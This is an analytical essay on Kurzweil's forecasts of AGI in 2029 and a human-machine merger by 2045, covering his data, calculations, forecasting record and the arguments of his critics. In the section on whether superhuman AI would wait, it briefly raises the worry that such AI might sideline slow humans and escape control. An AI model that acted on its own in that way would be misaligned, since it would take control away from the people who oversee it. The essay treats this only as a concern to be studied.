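Both books place the merger in a six-epoch history of the universe. In each epoch, evolution uses the existing way of handling information to create the next one.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Life |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Animals with brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | A species that makes tools |
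| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | Machines that master human intelligence |
| 5. The merger | Brains and computers together | Intelligence that can leave the Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | |

The epochs get shorter because each method is faster than the last. Evolution added about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months. In the sixth epoch, intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows. In 2005 Kurzweil hoped that intelligence might find a way around the speed of light, though he admitted this was highly speculative.

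In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that humanity is in the fourth epoch and that the fifth will begin when a machine passes the Turing test, which he expects in 2029. On that timeline, the fifth epoch begins about sixteen years before the Singularity, whereas in his 2005 book the two begin together.

The scheme of epochs explains why Kurzweil sees the merger as natural, but it is weak evidence that the merger will happen. The first four epochs are history, and someone could accept all of them and still expect the fourth to continue indefinitely, with people and machines remaining separate.

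### From AGI in 2029 to the Singularity in 2045

The 2024 book's path has five steps:

1. In 2029 an AI reaches AGI and passes a strict Turing test, in which judges question machines and people by text and can't tell which are which.
2. During the 2030s AI improves itself and becomes what the book's jacket calls "superintelligent", better than people by almost every measure.
3. With the help of this superhuman AI, engineers design brain-computer interfaces. Kurzweil expects the eventual form to be nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain through its capillaries.
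4. The nanobots link the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to simulated neurons in the cloud. The machine part of a person's mind soon has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.
5. The machine part keeps growing exponentially, and by 2045 it has multiplied human intelligence millions-fold.

The fourth and least familiar step rests on Kurzweil's view of the neocortex as a large stack of pattern recognisers, about 300 million by his count in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013). The skull limits how many more a person can grow. A data centre could simulate more without that limit, and he expects the extra layers to allow more abstract thought, as the last enlargement of the neocortex did for our ancestors.

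Kurzweil says that thinking with a brain linked to the cloud would feel much like ordinary thinking. Looking something up now takes five or ten seconds and obviously involves a separate device. With the link, the answer would just come to mind, and the person would not know whether it came from their neurons or the cloud.

For Kurzweil, AGI and superintelligence are therefore both stages on the way to the Singularity. In October 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the Singularity should take until 2045 if human-level AI was due in 2029 and its power was doubling so fast. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he answered that capable machines alone would only be like having more humans, and that the Singularity requires people to be able to do everything AI can do themselves. His definition excludes a world with superintelligent machines and unchanged people,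 which most other definitions of a singularity would include.

How much Kurzweil's claim commits him to depends on who counts as human. In 2005 he wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come out of human civilisation. If so, humanity could become superintelligent without any living person becoming more intelligent, and the claim would be true mostly by definition. His 2024 wording, about minds leaving the skull, is harder to satisfy in this way. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes a line combining the two ideas, that "the AIs will become part of us" and so we will be doing whatever they do.

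### How good must an AGI be?

Losey takes pages 63 to 69 of the 2024 book to mean that an AGI must match the best humans in every field, including law and engineering. He thinks this explains why Kurzweil kept to 2029 when others predicted earlier dates.

Kurzweil sounds more modest in interviews, but his wording is ambiguous. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he describes AGI as a computer that "can do anything a human can do". This could mean anything an ordinary person can do, or everything that at least one person can do. The second reading is close to Losey's.

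Kurzweil cleared up much of the ambiguity about his AGI prediction in an email of 22 June 2024, which Marcus (2024) reproduces in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*. Marcus had thought Kurzweil was moving his predicted date for AGI to about 2032. Kurzweil replied that he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction, and that AGI was "still defined as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can". He called writing as well as the best poets "a higher bar" and said a "mere" AGI might take longer to reach it.

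That contradicts Losey's reading, in which an AGI would already write as well as the best poets. The first chapter of the book also counts against his reading. Kurzweil writes there that an AI able to pass the Turing test will go far beyond the best humans "in most fields", and he presents this as a consequence of passing. One clumsy answer gives a machine away, so passing depends on its weakest skills. A machine that passes will have to hide its strongest ones, for instance by not solving every mathematics problem instantly. Kurzweil made much the same point in a 1991 interview, which TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits.

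In a *Guardian* interview from the same month, which PC Gamer quotes, Kurzweil distinguishes AGI from "human-level intelligence", which he says is "a little bit different" and generally means the ability of the most skilled humans in a particular domain. Losey seems to have applied this harder standard to AGI. Kurzweil expects AI to meet it in most respects by 2029 too, with a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, coming some years later.

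The email should count most, because Kurzweil wrote out his definition in it to correct a misunderstanding. That definition of AGI is close to the "well-educated adult" standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. But he has not kept to it strictly. Four months later he told Diamandis that the AI of 2029 would equal or beat any human at everything humans can do, which is Losey's standard or higher.

### Kurzweil against Good and Vinge

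The 2005 chapter quotes Good and Vinge at length, and Kurzweil presents them as forerunners. He agrees with them that an enormous change is coming but disagrees with them about nearly everything else.

| | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who becomes superintelligent? | A machine | A machine, a network or enhanced people | People, by merging with machines |
| Is it sudden? | Yes, an "explosion" | Perhaps "in the blink of an eye" | No, exponential growth up to 2045 |
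| Can anyone foresee it? | Only that it could go very well or very badly | Up to the event, but hardly beyond it | In outline, and people will adapt as it happens |

Kurzweil is much closer to Vinge on who becomes superintelligent. Merging people with machines is the third of Vinge's four routes to superintelligence, and Vinge thought it easier than pure AI. Kurzweil instead expects pure AI to come first and then build the links between people and machines.

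Kurzweil told Diamandis that he did not expect self-improving AI to cause a "hard takeoff", in which machines leap ahead almost at once. He expected exponential progress, which only looks like a leap towards the end. But both books contain something very like Good's explosion. In the 2005 chapter, he describes machines improving themselves in a cycle that unaided people can't follow, and imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour. Losey quotes page 69 of the 2024 book as predicting a "sudden explosion of knowledge" after AGI, with AI becoming "profoundly superhuman". The most consistent reading is that the machines' ability jumps around 2030 and people catch up gradually.

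Kurzweil's favourite image for the change, the "knee of the curve", is unhelpful because an exponential curve has no knee. Where it seems to bend depends only on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the trends were just reaching the knee, and in March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona that "we're at the knee of the curve".

Kurzweil has moved somewhat closer to Vinge's view on how well people can foresee life after the Singularity. In 2005 he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the event horizon, and described virtual bodies and swarms of nanobots that could imitate any object. In 2024 he wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI* quotes him telling *The New York Times* that "we can't anticipate what it is going to do" once people have built something with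 millions of times the brain's power.

Kurzweil still differs from Vinge about how long this ignorance will last. Vinge thinks people can't understand minds far above their own. Kurzweil expects people to gain such minds by merging with machines, so that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". If the merger works, the same people may fully understand in 2046 what was incomprehensible to them in 2024.

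### The distance from today's implants

The merger needs a connection between brain and computer that nobody is close to building. In October 2024 Kurzweil cited as an example Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which had put devices into two paralysed patients. They could control a computer by thought about as well as other people control one by hand. But the device reads a person's intentions, while Kurzweil's scheme also has to send thoughts back, throughout the upper levels of the brain and in a form that the neocortex treats as its own, which treating more patients or letting them type faster would not achieve.

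The nanobots are even further off. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins et al., 2019) proposes robots that could connect a brain to the cloud, and opens with Kurzweil's statement of the idea. The paper is a hypothesis about what such robots might do, and is a long way from a working device.

Kurzweil's forecasts have also done worse on brains than on machines. In 2005 he expected that within two decades we would understand in detail how every region of the human brain works, but neuroscientists still don't. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes a line from his 2024 book in which he concedes that our understanding of how neural processes lead to conscious decisions "remains quite limited". This gap matters more for his Singularity than for anyone else's, because his depends on brains as well as computers.

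Kurzweil's best reply is that AI will help with the engineering. If AI is superhuman in the 2030s, it can work out what neuroscientists have not, and the slow progress of the past is a poor guide to the pace after that. This is reasonable for design, but testing nanobots in living brains would still take years, which Kurzweil partly accepts. In the book's last chapter, he argues with Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed, and she suggests that American drug regulators could delay the nanobots. According to Losey, he agrees and says he put the Singularity in the 2040s for this reason.

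Kurzweil also replies that the link may not need implants. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports him saying, "It's not going to require surgery," and suggesting virtual reality or devices that detect brain activity from outside. Avoiding implants lowers the technical barrier but weakens the claim that people will merge with machines, because someone wearing a very good headset is still a person using a computer. It is hard to see how the mind would then no longer be confined to the brain.

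Many people would refuse to merge with machines. Kurzweil answers that nobody thought they wanted a mobile phone either, and now nearly everyone carries one. The comparison is a good reason to doubt people's predictions about whether they will want a new technology. It's less convincing about merging, because people couldn't set aside a machine in their body as easily as they can leave a phone at home.

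### Whether the person survives

By Kurzweil's figures, only about a millionth of an enhanced person's mind would be biological in 2045. That mind might live on under the person's name, but it isn't obvious that it would be the same person.

His reply starts from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time. Most people feel that it remains the same ship, at least for a while. Kurzweil points out that brains already replace their material gradually. A neuron replaces half its mitochondria within a month, some of the proteins at its connections last a few days, and certain filaments last about forty seconds. The neurons persist, but almost all their material is new within a few months, and nobody thinks this makes someone a different person.

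This is a good argument that a person doesn't depend on particular atoms, but it is much weaker when applied to the merger, which would add an enormous amount of material. The ship in the puzzle keeps its size and shape. A closer comparison would be a rowing boat with an aircraft carrier built around it, and it is hard to say whether that would be the same vessel. Childhood would be a better example for a defender of Kurzweil, since adults have far more knowledge and ability than they had as infants and are still the same people. But an adult mind isn't a million times the size of an infant's, and it grew in the same brain.

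To show what additional neocortex could achieve, Kurzweil likes to recall the last time our ancestors gained some, two million years ago, when "We became humans." He means this to be encouraging, but it weakens his case, because a different kind of creature replaced those ancestors rather than a cleverer version of them.

Gradual merging is at least easier to defend than copying as a way of remaining the same person. Kurzweil also expects that in the early 2040s nanobots will be able to copy the data in a living brain, and that people will keep backups of their minds. If a backup is switched on while the original is still alive, at most one of the two can be the person who was copied.

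### Whether superhuman AI would wait

By Kurzweil's timetable, superhuman AI exists for much of the 2030s before people have fully merged with it. Cassandra also raises this gap, and suggests that the machines might find people too slow to deal with and decide to do everything themselves. In Losey's summary, the reply is that people could keep up for a while by communicating through fully immersive virtual reality, until nanobots speed up their brains.

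Kurzweil's own numbers make this hard to believe. He puts the brain's processing at several hundred cycles a second and digital technology at several billion, a ratio of roughly ten million. At that ratio, a one-second wait for a person's answer would be equivalent to nearly four months for the machine. Virtual reality could improve what the person sees and hears, but the neurons producing the answer would be as slow as before.

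His more general answer is that people made AI and it already extends their minds, so it is not an invader from Mars and there are no two sides to be in conflict. That would fairly describe the world after the merger, but it assumes what Cassandra doubts, because in the 2030s the machines would still be separate, and somebody would have to ensure that they used their abilities to help people merge with them. When an interviewer asked him in March 2025 whether people would lose control of such systems, Kurzweil did not really answer the question, saying instead that "information is actually getting more positive".

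Kurzweil doesn't think success is guaranteed. In the 2024 introduction, he warns that people's survival is in question if they fail to meet the challenges of these technologies. But the merger can't solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI if people need cooperative superhuman AI to build it. This is the same as Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine must be docile. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter quotes Good's sentence about the last invention but stops just before that condition.

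## Kurzweil's dates: AGI in 2029, the Singularity in 2045

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and in 2005 that the Singularity would come in 2045. He has kept to both dates. Both predictions are based on the falling price of computing, but the first also depends on software and the second on people merging with machines. Evidence for one date may therefore be of very little use in judging the other.

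### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Kurzweil (2010) states it in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, "fundamental measures of information technology follow predictable and exponential trajectories". One such measure is the computing power that a dollar buys. He claims that the overall trend continues through wars and recessions, but doesn't claim to know which company or product will win.

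His explanation is that engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they had a strong reason to look for a replacement, and transistors began a new curve. Kurzweil counts five of these "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth.

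An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this into a small model. V is the power of computers and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Together they give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. If people also put exponentially more resources into computing, b rises and the growth becomes "doubly exponential", meaning the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Like Solomonoff's equations, the model assumes that new ideas never get harder to find.

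The law covers only information technologies. Kurzweil complains about critics who note that razors have gone from one blade to two to four and ask where the eight-blade razors are. The restriction is reasonable, but it gives him some freedom, because he also judges when a field has become an information technology. In 2010 he wrote that medicine had just become one. If brain nanobots turn out not to be an information technology, the law can't predict when they will arrive.

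### The data of 2005 and 2024

The main evidence in the 2005 book is a graph of the computing power that $1,000 buys, beginning with a machine from the 1890 US census. According to *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with an updated version of the graph, this computing power doubled every two years over the whole period and every year over the last thirty years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compares a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 he shared with other students at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing power per dollar in roughly forty years. He expected the next billionfold gain to take 25 years.

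In June 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now buys 135 billion. He called this a 75-quadrillion-fold increase, although his two figures give about 19 quadrillion. That error is only two doublings out of more than fifty, and it matters less than his inconsistent descriptions of the trend. In 2024 he called the graph "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time, in this case about eighteen months. In 2010 he had described the same growth as doubly exponential, which would make the line curve upwards.

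Other people's measurements don't show the acceleration either. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, found that the cheapest hardware in the years up to 2017 was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five years. In the previous quarter-century, it had improved tenfold every four years.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil. Its best fit to the old graph implies that price-performance doubles every 0.93 years, while recent studies put the doubling time at more than two years. The author argues that a short period captures only one paradigm, which naturally slows down before the next one takes over. The author also adds to the graph a 2023 graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion operations per second and costs $269.99, and thinks the trend has held.

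In 2005, Kurzweil's chart had $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. His own figure from 2024 works out at 1.35 × 10^14, about 74 times less. The projection has held in the sense that the 2024 figure looks right on a graph covering about twenty powers of ten, but a point on such a graph can look right and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### The 2045 calculation

The third chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book begins with estimates of one brain's computing capacity. One comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who studied the part of the retina that detects edges and movement. This tissue makes about ten million detections per second, and a computer needs about a hundred instructions to reproduce each one, so the total is 10^9 instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this tissue, which gives roughly 10^14 for the whole brain. Two other estimates,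 from hearing and from the cerebellum, come out at 10^14 and 10^15. Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 to be cautious.

Kurzweil put the combined capacity of ten billion human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy at least 10^17 calculations per second, so a year's new computers would match the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26, and a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

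The second column of figures below puts the numbers he gave in 2024 through the same steps, with spending unchanged and computing per dollar doubling every eighteen months:

| | 2005 figures | 2024 figures |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Ten billion brains | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| What $1,000 buys in 2045 | 10^26 | About 2 × 10^18 |
| What $1 trillion buys in 2045 | 10^35 | About 2 × 10^27 |
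| Multiple of all human brains | 1 billion | About 2,000 |

The later estimate of the brain is a hundred times lower, which helps him, but the figure for what $1,000 will buy in 2045 is about fifty million times lower. At that rate, the multiple would not reach a billion until about 2073. (His 2024 book gives a slightly faster doubling, every sixteen months, but that would still make the 2045 multiple only about 10,000.)

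The difference comes from the acceleration he expected in 2005. Getting from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. His higher starting figure of 10^20, based on using specialised chips and idle computers on the internet, still requires a doubling every eight months. He wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computing power was too low by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it was too low by a factor of a billion, about 21 years later. At eighteen months per doubling, those delays would be 15 and 45 years.

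So 2045 no longer follows from the original calculation. Kurzweil can reply that his definition of the Singularity has changed too, since he now expects each person's intelligence to grow a millionfold, which needs far less computing. That is fair, but it is quite a coincidence that the new definition and figures lead to the same year.

### Counting computation as intelligence

Kurzweil's chapter switches from "computation" to "intelligence" during the calculation. He writes that the intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but he calculated a number of operations per second.

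An example from the same chapter shows why hardware capacity isn't enough. Kurzweil calculates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock go through about 10^42 changes of state per second. If somebody could organise them, they would make a computer ten trillion times more powerful than all human brains. Without that organisation, which software provides in a computer, the rock does no useful computing. Kurzweil accepts this. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as writing that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient".

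Even with good software, a billion times as much computing power might not produce a billion times the intelligence. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a billionfold increase gives nine steps. Those steps might be very large, but the calculation doesn't measure their size.

AI Impacts also asks why the threshold should be a billion. By Kurzweil's figures, machines would match the whole human race in the early 2030s, which already sounds like a profound change. His book says that this "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence", which is a judgement about what counts as profound. The quantities in his model change smoothly through 2045, so he had to choose a date.

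A smaller problem is that Kurzweil compares all existing brains with the computers made in a single year, when he should count every computer in use. AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference as long as computers last only a few years.

### How he reached 2029

The 2029 date has a lower threshold, since it needs only one machine at human level. In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy hardware equal to a brain by about 2020, and he expected the software, which would come from studying the brain, to take about a decade longer. He reported that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and inferred that researchers would understand the brain well enough in time for 2029.

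AI Impacts points out that this doesn't follow. Exponential growth in scans shows that knowledge is growing quickly, but not how much is needed, so it can't show that the software would arrive by any particular year.

In 2024 Kurzweil gave Science Friday a simpler account. He said he had "figured we needed about a trillion calculations per second" to do what people can do, and had read the date off his graph. This can't be literally right, because by his own figures a trillion calculations per second already cost about seven dollars. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, which would roughly fit a date of 2029. He no longer mentioned studying the brain.

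He also recalled a Stanford conference held in response to his 1999 prediction. The experts agreed that human-level AI would come, but on average they expected it to take a hundred years. His estimate was probably much closer than theirs, whatever one thinks of how he derived it.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045 because faster hardware doesn't produce the necessary software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought the software would have to come from understanding the brain, copying one, or building an equivalent from scratch, and that all three were unlikely by then.

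On the first route, they argued that science advances irregularly and meets a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain would face the same difficulty, because a detailed scan doesn't explain how the parts behave. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. As for building from scratch, they saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially.

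Kurzweil answered within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only an essay from 2001. His main arguments were that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information once compressed, and that software does improve. Computers solved one standard planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 43,000 and faster processors only 1,000.

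The argument about the genome is weaker than it looks, because a short program can produce behaviour that is very hard to understand, and a brain also learns from years of experience that the genome doesn't contain. The argument about algorithms is better, but solving a known problem faster is different from finding out how to build a mind.

Developments since then support Kurzweil on AI but Allen and Greaves on the brain. Researchers built today's AI from scratch, training large networks on huge amounts of text and other data without first working out how the brain produces intelligence. The same general methods improved greatly with more computing power, so software followed hardware much more closely than Allen and Greaves expected. But neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how most brain regions work, as we would expect from the complexity brake.

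Engineers did not need a theory of the brain to build a machine that writes and reasons, so the brake is no longer a strong objection to Kurzweil's 2029 date. But they may well need one to connect that machine to the neocortex so that a person experiences its output as their own thoughts. The objection to his 2045 date is therefore about as strong as it was in 2011.

### His forecasting record

Kurzweil often supports his dates by pointing to his past successes. *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions Bill Gates' remark that nobody was better than Kurzweil at predicting the future of AI.

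His 2010 review covers the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 (78 percent) entirely correct, 12 (8 percent) "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" means that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. The first two groups add up to 86 percent, a figure that people often repeat, according to Luu's *Futurist predictions*.

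Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts this as true because music players and cameras are computers. He also predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence includes phones in shirt pockets and iPods worn as brooches.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent test of the predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers rated them separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, also from the 1999 book.

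| Who judged | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently, and Kurzweil put another 12 percent in a middle category. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that his wording makes the predictions hard to score. The predictions also vary a lot in difficulty. One of the 172 was "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional", which almost anyone could have got right. Many of the others depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

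Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, which seems about right. Being correct 30 or 40 percent of the time about specific developments ten years ahead is respectable, and most people would have done worse. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also used Kurzweil's predictions as one of five case studies.

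The pattern of Kurzweil's errors is more useful than the average. All the assessors agreed that five of his predictions for 2019 were false, mostly ones about virtual reality, such as a fully convincing sense of touch. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that he tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but forecasts software much better. His AGI forecast is mostly about software, while his forecast of the merger is mostly about hardware and biology.

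### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, which are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to pass two tests:

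- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The second test is hard even for a perfect imitation, because some candidate has to be ranked low, and a machine that was impossible to tell from a person could get that rank by bad luck. All candidates may invent a life story. The judges can't use computers to help them think, which presumably rules out running the transcripts through another AI. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

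People have already claimed success on much easier tests. In 2014 the organisers of one event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil was unimpressed and published his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported one of the better recent experiments, in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and then chose which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 passed a short test, but a judge with two hours has 24 times as long to find a weakness. A machine can get through five minutes of small talk without remembering much or reasoning about anything difficult.

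Forecasters mostly expect Kurzweil to win. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a forecasting question about this bet, 524 people put the chance at 85 percent. Forecasters on the same site see only a 12 percent chance that an AI will pass Suleyman's proposed test for AGI, turning $100,000 into $1 million, by 2030. They evidently don't think passing for human in conversation is the same as doing what a capable human can do, although the low figure may also reflect doubt that anyone will run the experiment.

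### The dates in December 2026

Forecasts for human-level AI have moved so much earlier that some forecasters now consider 2029 cautious. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. The group gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be roughly superintelligence, which Kurzweil expects in the 2030s.

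Replacing top AI researchers is a narrower milestone than Kurzweil's AGI, because it concerns one profession, but a harder one, because his AGI needs only the ability of an educated person. A machine could in principle reach either first. Still, it would be strange if an AI could do the work of the world's best researchers but not most of what a graduate can do at a desk. If the forecast is right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 is more likely to be too late than too early.

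The forecast may be wrong. That update shortened its estimates sharply, mainly because of evidence that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and a later update could lengthen them again. Some people think OpenAI's Astra is already an AGI. Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that he saw no reason to change his date but that AGI "probably will happen sooner than that".

He has not brought his date for the Singularity forward to match. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he still expected tiny robots to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s and human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045.

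The new forecasts provide little evidence about whether he is right about that. The AI Futures Project is predicting what software will be able to do, and its evidence comes from laboratories that write software. The merger also requires devices that work safely in a living brain for years, regulators who approve them and people who want them. Earlier AGI would give engineers a capable assistant sooner. But if it arrives in 2027 instead of 2029 and nothing else changes, they have eighteen years instead of sixteen to complete the merger by 2045.

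## Whether one leads to another

Kurzweil's timetable puts AGI sixteen years before the Singularity, with superhuman AI in between. Each step needs its own argument, because AI might never get much beyond human level, and even AI far beyond that level might change ordinary life only slowly.

### Chalmers's argument

I. J. Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke this reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose one to deny. He distinguishes three levels:

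- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"AI" in this sense is close to AGI, and AI++ is superintelligence by a demanding standard. The argument is:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
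3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would mean little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

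Chalmers has two main arguments that there will be human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Progress since then has made the eventual arrival of human-level AI the safest of his premises.

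The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail, isn't extendible either, because better scanning can at most produce a perfect copy, which would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models all come from machine learning, so this step looks fairly secure too. Someone who denies it would have to hold that humans are close to the greatest possible intelligence, or that our ability to build minds happens to run out at exactly our own level.

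Most of the difficulty is in the step from AI+ to AI++. This step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began the series. If the gains shrink with each generation, the machines may never become much more intelligent than those people.

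Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink, because a 10 percent increase in ability would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. His example is Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for him to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

Percentages like these make sense only if intelligence has a scale, which many people doubt. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that doesn't need one. It needs a single capacity that improves itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that capacity and others that people care about, such as doing science. If the correlation is weak, programming ability could explode while everything else stayed much the same.

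A system well below human level could in principle improve itself until it surpassed people, so the self-improvement that leads to superintelligence could begin before AGI exists. People are just the clearest example so far of something intelligent enough to start that process.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence. But he rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he doesn't think Turing provides it.

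The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high over many generations of machines. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example is therefore about design ability rather than intelligence. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, although they don't show that it is false.

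His own argument against it starts from the observation that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, leaving the deeper and warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

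Genewein and colleagues answer that training more human researchers takes years, but a company with artificial researchers could run eighteen times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the company could run the extra copies at no additional cost after about fifteen months.

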